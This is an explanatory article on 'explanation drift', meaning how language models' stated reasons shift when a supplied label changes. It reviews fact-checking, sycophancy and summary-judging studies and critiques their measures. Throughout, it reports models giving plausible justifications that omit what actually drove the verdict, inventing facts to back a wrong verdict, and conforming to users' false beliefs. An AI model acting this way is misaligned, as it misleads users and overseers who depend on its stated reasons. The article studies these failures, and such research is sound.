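# Explanation drift in language models: how justifications change with the assigned label

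## What explanation drift is

Explanation drift is a change in the reasons a language model gives when someone changes a label in its prompt but not the evidence. A label is a short tag that the prompt attaches to the item being judged, such as "False", "deceptive" or "written by an LLM". People use language models to check claims, grade texts and decide refund requests. They often ask for reasons because, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, users want to know how a model reached an answer before they decide whether to rely on it. If the reasons depend partly on the label, a reader who thinks they are based only on the item is mistaken.

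In an invented example, a user gives a model the claim that new bus lanes cut commute times by a quarter, along with one line of evidence from a transport report: commute times fell by 25 percent on the three routes with bus lanes and by 6 percent across the city. The user says the claim is true and asks for a justification. The model writes that the 25 percent fall on the routes with bus lanes matches the claim. The user then changes only the word "true" to "false" and asks again. This time the model writes that the claim is about commute times in general, which fell by only 6 percent across the city. Both justifications give the report's figures accurately, but they rely on different readings of the claim and treat different figures as decisive.

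### Definition and notation

Write x for the evidence, meaning everything in the prompt that bears on the answer: here, the claim and the line from the report. Write y for the assigned label, which a user or experimenter puts into the prompt and which may be right, wrong or beside the point. The model M then produces a justification e with probability M(e | x, y). Most systems pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can yield different justifications on different runs, and M(e | x, y) describes the whole spread of texts the model might write. Explanation drift between the labels y and y′ means that

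M(e | x, y) ≠ M(e | x, y′), with the same x on both sides.

The same prompt without any assigned label, the no-label condition, gives a baseline M(e | x).

Drift is defined over the range of texts a model might write, so one pair of differing justifications does not establish it. Two runs with the same label might differ just as much. Researchers cannot list every possible text, so they compare a measurable property φ(e), such as a justification's length or the facts it cites. For example, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, count an explanation as stable if the average of φ(e) stays the same when the label changes. Such a test detects only differences in the property φ measures. If φ measures length, the test cannot distinguish two justifications of equal length that cite opposite facts.

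Explanation drift requires x to stay strictly fixed. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide an Airbnb refund request about hot water that ran out after ten minutes, with three similar past cases in the prompt. When the past cases had weak grounds for a refund, a sampled reason called the problem a "significant difference" under the policy. When they had strong grounds, such as a home with no running water, a sampled reason called it "a minor inconvenience". This is not explanation drift, because the facts in the prompt changed along with the reasons.

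### Why some change is normal

Language models of the usual kind write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each choice depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, write the probability of a whole explanation as a product, which in the present notation is

M(e | x, y) = M(e₁ | x, y) × M(e₂ | x, y, e₁) × … × M(eₙ | x, y, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁).

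The label y appears in every factor. It also affects later words indirectly, through the earlier ones. Once the first sentence has mentioned the citywide figure, the next sentence builds on it. Small effects multiply across tokens, so if the label "False" makes each of the 40 tokens in a justification 5 percent more likely, the whole justification becomes 1.05⁴⁰, or about seven times, as likely. We should therefore expect some drift from any model that conditions on its full prompt, and a changed justification is by itself weak evidence that anything went wrong.

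A model also conditions its explanation on an answer when nobody assigns a label. In what Sun calls predict-then-explain, the model first predicts an answer ŷ from the input and then draws an explanation from p(z | x, ŷ). This is M(e | x, y) with the model's own answer in place of the label. An experimenter who assigns a label therefore replaces the answer the model would normally supply, and can observe how the explanation changes.

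Explanation drift can also occur in models that don't write in strict sequence. Masked diffusion models start with a row of hidden tokens and fill them in any order, so they can write a justification to fit a verdict that is already there. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, fixed a wrong verdict in the output of one such model, LLaDA-8B, and let it fill in the justification, using real-world claims with evidence in the prompt. The model justified the wrong verdict in 56 percent of cases, mostly through faulty logic (37 percent of all cases) and sometimes through invented facts (13 percent). In the other 44 percent, it wrote a justification that contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the right answer. Another language model classified the justifications, so these percentages are approximate, but they suggest that a label makes a matching justification more likely without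 guaranteeing it.

### Drift and changed verdicts

A label can change the answer as well as the reasons. Write v for the verdict, the answer the model itself gives. When a model produces both a verdict and a justification,

M(e | x, y) = Σᵥ M(v | x, y) × M(e | x, y, v),

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. M(v | x, y) is the chance of each verdict under the label, and M(e | x, y, v) is the spread of reasons that accompany a given verdict. A label that affects only the verdict will still produce drift, of a rather uninteresting sort: a model that has switched from denying a refund to approving it will give reasons for approving it.

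Current models differ in how far labels move their verdicts. Yao and colleagues kept the three past cases the same and changed only the decisions recorded on them, from DENY to APPROVE. Across 65 close-call requests, this raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Approval rates also rose for Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The study detected no movement toward the labels for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with one set of past cases Sol's verdicts moved away from them. An average near zero can hide opposite shifts. With that same set, the APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. These figures cover only verdicts, and a model may still change its reasons when its verdicts stay the same.

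Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found cases of that in *MEDEQUALQA*. They changed only the patient's pronouns in medical questions and compared the reasoning GPT-4.1 wrote for each version. They scored how similar the reasoning was in meaning, with 1 as the closest match. The average was above 0.80, and the least similar 5 percent of pairs fell below roughly 0.73 to 0.75. In pairs they read from around that cut-off, the model named a different symptom as decisive, reordered the steps or left one out, sometimes without changing the final diagnosis. All three of their comparisons are between different pronouns, so some of this may be the ordinary variation between two runs of the same prompt.

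A researcher can separate drift from a changed verdict by keeping only the items on which the model gave the same verdict under both labels. This same-verdict comparison holds v fixed and tests whether M(e | x, y, v) differs from M(e | x, y′, v). Any systematic difference is then in the reasons the model gives for the same verdict.

### Three roles a label can play

Whether drift is a fault depends on what the label is doing in the prompt.

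The label can be what the model is asked to explain. Zhao and Daumé gave models a hotel review and asked for the main reasons why it was deceptive or truthful, according to the model's own prediction. In this case the justification should change with the label, because a reason that fits both labels gives no grounds for choosing between them. In their opening example, GPT-4 drifted too little, citing the review's very positive language as a sign both that it was authentic and that it was fake. The invented bus-lane texts meet this standard because each offers a reason specific to the label the user asked the model to justify.

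A label can also be a hint about the right answer, when the user wants the model's own verdict but the prompt contains someone else's. For example, Serafeimidi (2025), in *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, added the sentence "This claim is considered [LABEL]" to fact-checking prompts. A model can reasonably use such a hint, since a competent fact-checker's rating is information, but if the hint changes the verdict or the reasons, the justification should acknowledge it. In the refund study, DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in none of six runs when the three weak past cases were marked DENY, and in all six when the same cases were marked APPROVE. Although the past decisions had changed the verdict, the sampled reason for approval cited only the policy's rule on amenities that do not work. The prompt asked for a single sentence, which may partly explain the omission.

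If the prompt tells the model to judge by the evidence alone, as Serafeimidi's did, the model should ignore the label, and admitting the label's influence is no longer enough.

Finally, a label can be an irrelevant tag, such as a note on which system wrote a summary when the only question is which summary is better. Changing such a tag should change neither the verdict nor the justification. Deciding that a tag is irrelevant takes some knowledge of the task. Ghosh and colleagues treat pronouns as irrelevant to the reasoning, yet the conditions they list behind shifts in the decisive symptom include a history of breast cancer and hirsutism, a pattern of excess hair growth diagnosed in women. A patient's sex affects the likely causes of both, so a changed justification might be medically sound. Relevance also depends on the question. "Written by an LLM" is irrelevant to which of two summaries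 is more accurate, but it is the very thing to explain when a user asks what marks a text as machine-written.

### Faithfulness, evidence support and plausibility

Drift is a relation between justifications. A single justification can also be good or bad in several ways, which the literature has not always distinguished.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a justification reflects what produced the verdict. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example of unfaithful justifications. A model had to say whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When "plausible" was option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. The order of the options seems to have produced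 the answer, but neither explanation mentions it.

Evidence support is how well the supplied evidence backs the justification, regardless of the model's internal process. In one failure Devasier reports, the claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but contained no dates. The model rejected the claim with the justification that she was confirmed on September 26, a date it had made up.

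Plausibility is how convincing a justification looks to a reader. Both invented bus-lane texts are plausible because someone who saw only one would probably accept it. Both also describe the report accurately, so they do well on evidence support. A reader could not tell from either text that the user had supplied the answer.

The term "faithfulness" can be confusing because some researchers, including Serafeimidi, use it to mean evidence support. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls evidence support "input faithfulness", distinguishes it from "reasoning faithfulness", and notes that many researchers confuse the two. An earlier paper, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), avoided the word for its own measures. It scored whether an explanation was grounded in the input, which it called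 factuality, separately from whether the prediction followed from the explanation as a human would read it. It found that explanations failed on factuality more often.

Confusing faithfulness with plausibility is the more dangerous mistake. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case, because readers will trust it. The mistake is also the hardest to catch, because nobody can directly observe the process that a faithful justification should reflect. By contrast, anyone can check a justification against the evidence, and a survey can measure how convincing people find it. Sun calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem and reports that training a model to do better on one measure does not reliably improve its score on others. Tests for drift measure faithfulness only indirectly. As Tapwal and colleagues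 say of their own test, stability under an irrelevant tag is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A model that wrote the same stock sentence about every item would show no drift, even though the sentence explained nothing.

### An unsettled term

"Explanation drift" is a new term with no standard definition. Serafeimidi used it in 2025 for changes across label conditions, and Tapwal and colleagues used it in 2026 for changes on items where the verdict stayed the same. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), Dhayalkar used it for changes between training epochs (passes through the training data) in the importance an attribution method assigns to each input token. That usage involves no assigned label and no written justification.

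Other papers use similar terms with different meanings. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical fact-checking, "reasoning drift" means that a model fixes on a part of the claim that is not central to its truth. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) uses "semantic drift" in a sense closer to explanation drift, to mean the distance between the rationales a model writes for a programming task before and after someone edits the prompt. Masking the function's name raised the median distance from 0 to about 0.24, and human readers start to notice differences at about 0.30. More than half of the rationales that moved by 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the original tests. The edits changed the task description, so x did not stay fixed.

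## Fact-checking with a true or false verdict supplied

A simple way to look for explanation drift is to tell a model that a claim is true or false, then ask for its own verdict with reasons. Serafeimidi did this in a June 2025 bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, listing explanation drift in the abstract as one of the experiment's targets. The thesis covers only two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but it is worth studying closely because Serafeimidi printed the prompts in full. Their wording helps explain results that are hard to understand from the scores alone.

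### The experiment

The claims came from two datasets. QuanTemp contains real-world claims about quantities and dates. Professional fact-checkers have rated these claims, and the dataset sorts them into True, False and Conflicting (roughly, partly true). Serafeimidi used 350 of them, all from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, and removed the passage stating PolitiFact's verdict from the evidence. HoVer contains claims that a reader can check only by combining facts from several sentences or pages of Wikipedia, and it labels each one SUPPORTED or NOT_SUPPORTED. Serafeimidi used 150 of these, 50 each for claims that need two, three and four pieces of evidence.

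Each claim was presented in eight styles of prompt. The minimal style gives the claim and the evidence and asks "Thoughts?" The role-based style tells the model that it is an expert fact-checker, the chain-of-thought style tells it to think step by step, and the few-shot style first shows it three worked examples. Support-Refute asks which parts of the evidence support the claim and which refute it before the model gives a verdict. Arguments asks for three arguments on each side, if the evidence contains them. The other two styles, Correlation and FOLK, use two prompts in sequence. Correlation first asks how the evidence relates to the claim, with seven options from definite support to no relation. FOLK first asks the model to split the claim into parts, turn each into a question and answer the questions from the evidence.

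Each style came in several versions that differed in one sentence, "This Claim is considered [LABEL]". One version left the sentence out and another gave the correct label. Each of the others gave every claim the same label, which was True, False or Conflicting on QuanTemp and SUPPORTED or NOT_SUPPORTED on HoVer. Each model produced 18,800 answers. It answered each version only once, so the thesis does not measure how much a justification varies between identical runs.

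Most of the styles also tell the model to decide based only on the evidence. The minimal style does not, so the model could take the label as a hint.

### How often verdicts matched a wrong label

On QuanTemp, verdicts wrongly matched the supplied label most often when it was "False". GPT-4o-mini's verdict did so on 47 to 73 percent of claims in most styles, and Llama's on 38 to 68 percent in six of the eight styles. The rate for "Conflicting" was 39 to 58 percent in most styles, and the rate for "True" was 8 to 24 percent in all but one. The instruction to use only the evidence did little to prevent wrong matches. The role-based style includes it, but its match rate for "False" was still between 50 and 70 percent.

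It is unclear what these are percentages of. Serafeimidi defines the rate as matches to the supplied label "when that is not the same as the correct label", which suggests a share of the claims given a wrong label. But the thesis then gives Llama's figures for "False" as shares "of all claims". *NumTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced QuanTemp under an earlier name, reports that 57.93 percent of the full dataset is False. With that mix, a model could wrongly answer "False" on at most about 42 percent of all claims, so a rate of 73 percent could not be a share of all claims.

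The 350 claims may have a different mix, however. QuanTemp puts PolitiFact's middle ratings, such as "half true" and "barely true", under Conflicting, so a sample drawn only from PolitiFact could contain far fewer False claims. Serafeimidi doesn't report how many of the 350 were False. Still, if the rate were 73 percent of all claims, at least about 255 of the 350 would have to be something other than False. If there were only that many, the model must have called nearly every one of them False. The first reading is therefore more likely.

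A bigger problem is that the match rate includes errors the model would have made anyway. With no label, GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong verdict on 31 to 45 percent of QuanTemp claims, depending on the style, and Llama on 41 to 50 percent. Some of those wrong verdicts were presumably "False" already. For claims on which the label y is wrong, the label's own effect is the difference

M(v = y | x, y) − M(v = y | x),

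and the thesis reports only the first term. Suppose that a model with no label calls 40 out of 100 true or conflicting claims False, and that it calls 60 of them False when the prompt says they are false. The match rate is 60 percent, but the label has added only 20 wrong verdicts.

There is some reason to think the missing term is large. Bordea (2025), in *Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs*, a thesis from the same student project, tested four other small models on QuanTemp and HoVer. Most did better on false claims than on true or conflicting ones in QuanTemp, and better on supported claims than on unsupported ones in HoVer. A lean toward answering "False" on QuanTemp and "Supported" on HoVer would produce this pattern. The same two labels had higher match rates in Serafeimidi's results, with "False" far above "True" on QuanTemp and SUPPORTED above NOT_SUPPORTED on HoVer. Part of the gap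 between "False" and "True" may therefore come from a lean the models already had, rather than from the supplied label.

A bias toward one verdict cannot explain all the results, because correct labels also changed verdicts. In *Explainable Fact Checking with LLMs*, a poster on the same work, Serafeimidi reports that a correct label usually raised accuracy by 1 to 40 percent. The exceptions were four styles with Llama on HoVer, where accuracy fell.

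### What G-Eval measures

Serafeimidi scored the justifications with G-Eval, which uses a language model as the grader. The model first writes a list of evaluation steps. It then receives the claim, the evidence and the justification, and follows the steps to give a score from 1 to 5. The score measures evidence support, although Serafeimidi calls it faithfulness.

When the prompt called every QuanTemp claim False, the average G-Eval score in most styles stayed within about 0.1 points of the no-label average, and the same was true on HoVer. The minimal, role-based and Arguments styles still scored about 4.3 to 4.5, even though their match rates were 50 to 70 percent. Serafeimidi concludes that G-Eval "does not consistently penalise label drift".

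Correct labels didn't reliably raise the scores either. The average score fell in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and style on QuanTemp, and in 12 of the 16 on HoVer. By contrast, Bordea found that the four other models' explanations scored higher when the prompt supplied the correct label. But Bordea's labelled prompt also asked only for a justification, without a verdict, so the task changed along with the label.

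### Why one-sided reasons score well

A tax claim that V and colleagues use as an example shows how a justification can change completely and still be supported by the evidence. The claim is that under a Republican plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. According to the evidence, 8 million households earning up to $86,100 would face an average increase of $794, but only 6.5 percent of the nearly 122 million households in the bottom three income groups would face any increase. A model can therefore draw on real evidence whichever verdict it is given, citing the $794 if told that the claim is true and the 6.5 percent if told that it is false. The official rating is False, but the claim is hard enough that V and colleagues show two of three versions of a fact-checking system answering Conflicting.

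A simple model of an evidence-support grader is the ratio

support(e) = (statements in e that x backs) / (all statements in e).

Both tax justifications would get the full score of 1. The ratio doesn't count evidence that a justification leaves out, so a writer can pick only the facts on one side without lowering the score. To penalise that, a grader would also have to check how much of the relevant evidence the justification covers.

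G-Eval is less mechanical than this ratio, but the project's students gave it instructions with a similar emphasis. Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, prints a full G-Eval prompt from the same project. Its criteria say that the explanation should use only information in the evidence and should not make up facts, but they don't mention omitted evidence. Serafeimidi's prompt may have differed in detail, and Serafeimidi's thesis does not name the grading model. Marinov used Llama 3.1 8B.

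Marinov also tested the scores on justifications for 350 PolitiFact claims from QuanTemp. Justifications for wrong verdicts averaged 4.88, slightly above the 4.75 for right ones, although the median was higher for right ones. The scores had almost no relation to how closely a justification resembled PolitiFact's own explanation (a rank correlation of 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). Adding sentences that were on topic but had no basis in the evidence barely lowered the scores, although G-Eval is supposed to penalise such additions.

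The grader did catch some errors. It gave a 1 to a justification that reversed a poll, stating that more than 80 percent of Egyptians did not oppose American aid when PolitiFact had found that about 80 percent did. That justification contradicted its evidence, which a one-sided justification doesn't have to do.

Searching for specific flaws may separate good justifications from bad ones more sharply. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, sorts flawed explanations into types. It reports flaws in 91.2 percent of the fact-checks that reached a wrong conclusion and in 8.8 percent of those that reached a right one. The two figures add up to 100, so they may instead describe how the flawed explanations divide between wrong and right conclusions. On either reading, flaws are linked to wrong verdicts much more clearly than low G-Eval scores are. *Justified or Just Convincing?*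 (2026) treats "error verifiability", the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their justifications, as a separate quality. Two well-supported texts for opposite verdicts would score poorly on this measure.

*Improving the fact-checking performance of language models* (2025) uses models' ability to argue either side. A large model writes one justification that supports the claim and another that refutes it, each from its own pool of evidence, and a separately trained model gives the verdict. Serafeimidi's Arguments style also asks for both sides, but in a single prompt that still contains the label. Its verdicts matched a wrong "False" label about as often as those of the minimal style, so asking for both sides was evidently not enough to offset a wrong label in the prompt.

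The thesis does not measure explanation drift directly. Serafeimidi did not calculate how much a model's texts for the same claim differed between labels, and the average score could stay flat whether the justifications changed entirely or not at all. The reasons almost certainly changed when a label changed the verdict, but the thesis has no evidence on whether they changed for claims where the verdict stayed the same. Serafeimidi preserved the outputs, so someone could still compare the justifications for those claims.

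### Removing the label from the verdict step

FOLK was the style least affected by wrong labels, with match rates of 3 to 23 percent in the poster. For "Conflicting", most styles had rates of 39 to 58 percent, while FOLK's was at most 7 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 3 percent with Llama. Serafeimidi found this notable because FOLK did poorly otherwise. With no label, it had the lowest accuracy on QuanTemp for both models, at 54.9 and 49.7 percent, and the lowest evidence-support scores, at 4.04 and 3.88.

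The appendix suggests an explanation. FOLK's first prompt contains the label sentence and asks for the questions and answers. Its second prompt, which asks for the verdict and the explanation, contains only the claim and the text from the first step. The label is gone. If c stands for the questions and answers, then

M(v | x, y) = Σ_c M(c | x, y) × M(v | claim, c).

The label y appears only in the first factor. It can affect the verdict by changing how the model answers the small questions, but the model's input when it decides the verdict does not include the statement that the claim "is considered False". With a single prompt, the label would be present at both stages.

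The second prompt also leaves out the original evidence, so the model gives its verdict without any evidence that the first step failed to copy into an answer. Omitting the label and losing some of the evidence may explain why FOLK was both resistant to labels and inaccurate without them.

Correlation also works in two steps, but unlike FOLK, it repeats the label sentence in the second. With Llama, it was among the six styles that wrongly matched "False" on at least 38 percent of claims, so two steps alone are clearly not enough to produce FOLK's resistance. Correlation did relatively well against "Conflicting", so repeating the label doesn't always determine the result. The styles differ in other ways too, and only a direct test would isolate the cause. A researcher could add the label sentence to FOLK's second prompt, remove it from Correlation's, and change nothing else.

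Removing the label from the verdict step does not necessarily remove its influence. In a relevant test, Devasier took the justifications that LLaDA-8B had been made to write for wrong verdicts, masked giveaway words such as "true" and "false", and asked the model for a fresh verdict. Accuracy was 57.3 percent, against 97.1 percent with justifications written by people. The reasoning written to fit the wrong verdict still misled the model after the verdict was hidden. FOLK's first step asks for short factual answers, which probably leave less room for this than a full justification would. A cautious designer would leave the label out of both steps, or keep the evidence in the second prompt so that the model can check the answers against it.

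### The few-shot exception

The few-shot style also had low match rates on QuanTemp, which is harder to explain. Each of its three worked examples contains a label and an answer that agrees with it. One claim ends with "(This Claim is considered False.)" and its answer begins with "Label: False". The other two do the same for Conflicting and True. A model could wrongly learn from these examples to copy the label. Yet with "False" as the fixed label, few-shot and FOLK were the only styles with match rates below 30 percent for both models. With "Conflicting", few-shot's rate was under 3 percent for Llama, though not for GPT-4o-mini.

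The layout of the prompt may be part of the reason. In the examples, the label sentence is attached to the claim. For the claim the model has to judge, the label sentence appears at the top of the prompt, before the examples, so the model may not connect it to the claim. The examples also show explanations that refer to the evidence, which could encourage the model to do the same. Serafeimidi did not test either possibility.

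The resistance did not carry over fully to HoVer, where the few-shot match rate for SUPPORTED was 27 to 33 percent. The thesis recommends few-shot prompting as the best balance of accuracy, evidence support and resistance to labels. Few-shot prompting has weaker support than FOLK's design as protection against labels, because nothing in the prompt's structure separates the label from the verdict.

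### Later studies with supplied beliefs

In 2026 several researchers gave models a user's belief about a factual question, which is close to supplying a verdict. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user thinks, and they measured it by the models' answers rather than the reasons the models gave.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares answers with and without a stated belief and reports the change, which the Delft thesis does not do. It covers both correct and incorrect beliefs. It also counts wrong answers and uncertain answers separately, which distinguishes a model that adopts a false belief from one that only becomes unsure.

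*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses two measures of sycophancy in 1.2 million trials with false medical claims. When the false claim is in the first message, any wrong answer that agrees with it counts as sycophantic. This measure has the same weakness as Serafeimidi's match rate, since the model might have given that answer without the claim. In the other set-up, the model answers before the user brings up the false claim, and only a reversal of a correct answer counts. This excludes errors the model had already made. However, challenging an answer differs from supplying a label in the original prompt, so a model might be swayed by one and not the other.

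Not every real shift is a fault, either. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty. This is relevant to the Delft results, where the models are right on only 50 to 69 percent of claims. They must be close to undecided on many of those claims, so a small nudge could change the verdict. Newer models may be harder to nudge, but the refund study by Yao and colleagues found that they differ widely, so the match rates for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B are a poor guide to any particular current model.

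## Judging summaries under swapped source labels

The Delft thesis did not settle how much a model's reasons change when the label changes but the verdict stays the same. Tapwal and colleagues measured this in the fullest formal treatment of drift so far. In their study, the judge has to decide only which of two summaries is better, and the labels name the summaries' sources, which are irrelevant to that decision. The raw counts in the study's appendix support some of its conclusions better than others.

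### The summaries and the labels

The judges were five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. Each judge read a document of 500 to 1,200 tokens and two summaries of it, then returned a verdict (summary 1, summary 2 or a tie). Under the plain prompt, it also gave two to four sentences of explanation. All runs used temperature 0, so the models always picked their most likely next token.

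The labels were "LLM" and "TradML", which refers to traditional extractive systems that build a summary by copying sentences from the document. Real summaries from the two kinds of system differ too much in quality to test the effect of labels. The judges preferred the language model's summary in at least 970 of 1,000 comparisons with each of four extractive systems. Most of the experiments therefore use equal-content pairs, in which one language model writes two paraphrases with the same meaning and the experimenters tag one "LLM" and the other "TradML". Two people independently checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them, respectively, to be ties. The prompt asked for 500-word summaries, which are longer than the shortest documents, so the paraphrases often had little room to differ in what they left out.

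The judges saw these pairs under five conditions:

- Blind shows no labels and serves as the no-label condition.
- Truth tags summary 1 "LLM" and summary 2 "TradML".
- Flip swaps the two tags.
- Placebo attaches placebo labels, badges that look credible but carry no information about the summaries.
- Reveal-After asks for a verdict under the Flip labels, then shows the Truth labels and lets the judge revise.

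The name "Truth" is misleading for equal-content pairs. A language model wrote both summaries in these pairs, so the "TradML" tag is always false. Truth and Flip differ only in which summary has which tag.

### Cue invariance and how to measure drift

Tapwal and colleagues use "cue" for anything shown with the texts that is not evidence about them, such as a source label. A judge is cue-invariant if changing the cue, with the texts fixed, changes neither its verdicts nor the average of any measured property of its justifications. With y as the source label and E for an average, that means

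M(v | x, y) = M(v | x) and E[φ(e) | x, y] = E[φ(e) | x].

They call a failure of the first equation "outcome anchoring" and a failure of the second "rationale anchoring." They measure drift using only the pairs for which the judge gave the same verdict under Flip and Blind.

To compare two justifications, they use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The distance between justifications a and b is

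δ(a, b) = (1 − cos(a, b)) / 2,

which runs from 0 to 1. Drift is the average of this distance between the Flip and Blind justifications.

Suppose a judge evaluates three pairs of summaries. On one pair its verdict changes under Flip, so that pair is excluded. On the other two the verdict stays the same. The justifications for the first of these have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). (Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.) Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and their distance is (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2. For the second, the cosine is 0.9 and the distance is 0.05. The judge's drift is the mean of the two distances, (0.2 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.125.

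Blind prompts contain no source labels, which weakens the comparison with Flip. If the Flip justification has "the LLM summary" where the Blind one has "Summary 1", the distance between them grows even when the reasons are the same. Comparing Truth with Flip would reduce this problem because both prompts contain the same two labels.

Distance measures how far a justification moved but not in which direction, so the study also scores label-aligned rhetoric. It compares the embedding of each Flip justification with the embeddings of two descriptors, one for the label that the cue favours and one for the opposite label. A justification scores 1 if it is closer to the favoured descriptor, 0 if it is closer to the opposite one, and 0.5 if it is equally close to both. The final score is the average over the same-verdict pairs.

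### Is the reported drift plausible?

Drift under labels was about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges, which Tapwal and colleagues take as evidence of substantial rewriting. They also changed the summaries themselves, either padding one with redundant text or rewriting it in a more confident tone. Those changes alter x, so the result is not strictly explanation drift, but the same distance measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28. On these figures, changing a label shifts the justification roughly three to ten times as far as editing a summary does.

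That would be surprising, and the formula gives a reason to doubt it. Since cos = 1 − 2δ, distances of 0.75 and 0.81 correspond to cosines of −0.50 and −0.62. The vectors for two short texts that defend the same verdict on the same two summaries would have to point in largely opposite directions.

Other studies report distances much smaller than this. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.87 between two models' summaries of the same article, a distance of 0.065. Justifications vary more than that. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score the same earnings calls and explain their scores. The average cosine between the models' explanations ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, depending on what they were scoring, or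 distances of about 0.14 to 0.30. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, a small study of 30 student essays, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared models' reasons with a human rater's. Even the least similar pair had a cosine of about 0.21, or a distance of 0.40.

Cosines from different embedding models are not strictly comparable. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) shows that 0.8 can mean "very similar" with one model and "barely related" with another. But the usual distortion is that unrelated texts get large positive cosines, which makes an average of −0.50 for closely related texts even harder to believe.

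The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 may actually be cosine similarities. If so, the distances would be about 0.10 to 0.13, within the range for the rewritten summaries, and the labels changed the justifications only modestly. This is a guess, and the figure is hard to check because the study doesn't name its embedding model. The study also has no control for sampling noise or harmless changes to the prompt, so even a reliable distance would be hard to attribute to the label.

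The rhetoric scores are no easier to interpret. Mistral had the highest, at about 0.43, followed by Llama at 0.25 to 0.35, while Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr scored between 0.00 and 0.10. A score of 0.43 means that fewer than half of Mistral's justifications were closer to the favoured descriptor. A score near zero means that nearly all were closer to the opposite descriptor, not that they were neutral. Some justifications may have been closer to one descriptor for reasons unrelated to the label, such as shared vocabulary. Scoring the Blind justifications against the same descriptors would show how much of the alignment was there without a label. For the models with higher scores, placebo labels produced about as much alignment as real ones, which also suggests that the score may not track the label's meaning.

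### Do the verdicts follow the label?

The raw counts are a clearer test of verdicts. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 under the plain prompt, which asks directly for a verdict and a brief explanation.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
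| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

None of the five judges prefers summary 1 under Truth and summary 2 under Flip, as a judge that favours the "LLM" tag should. Gemma's preference for summary 1 rises from 540 to 1,000 under Truth, but also to 800 under Flip, when summary 1 carries the other tag. Mistral and Zephyr choose summary 1 every time under both conditions.

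Two quantities separate what a label says from the mere fact that labels are there:

content effect = (Truth − Flip) / 2

presence effect = (Truth + Flip) / 2 − Blind.

For Gemma, the content effect is (1,000 − 800) / 2 = 100 pairs, or 10 percentage points, and the presence effect is 900 − 540 = 360 pairs, or 36 points. Llama's are 5 and 34 points. The other three have a content effect of zero and presence effects of 29 to 49 points. Mistral and Zephyr are at the maximum of 1,000, which could hide some influence of content, but Qwen is below the maximum and still gives 750 both times. The Placebo column fits the same pattern, since badges with no information moved four of the judges toward summary 1 by 21 to 45 points and moved Qwen 23 points the other way.

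The labels change the judges' verdicts, so the judges are not cue-invariant. But the counts don't show that the judges favour the source the label names.

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the verdicts with a ratio, the share of all movement away from Blind that goes toward the label-favoured verdict. With the plain prompt, the ratio under Truth is 1.00 for every judge, which Tapwal and colleagues call maximal anchoring. However, the judges never returned a tie under this prompt, so any net movement toward one summary is movement away from the other. A shift of a single pair out of 1,000 would also give a ratio of 1.00. Under Flip the ratio is about 0, which is consistent with the raw counts, which show that the verdicts did not follow the swapped tags.

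The appendix is inconsistent in places. Under Flip, the favoured summary is summary 2 in the study's formulas but summary 1 in some captions. One table shows Qwen moving 27 points into ties under Placebo, although the raw counts contain no ties. The meaning of "summary 1" is also unclear. The study randomised the order of presentation, so if the name always refers to the same text, neither position nor label explains its score of 1,000 under both Truth and Flip. If the name refers to whichever summary comes first in the prompt, the labels seem to trigger a preference for the first slot.

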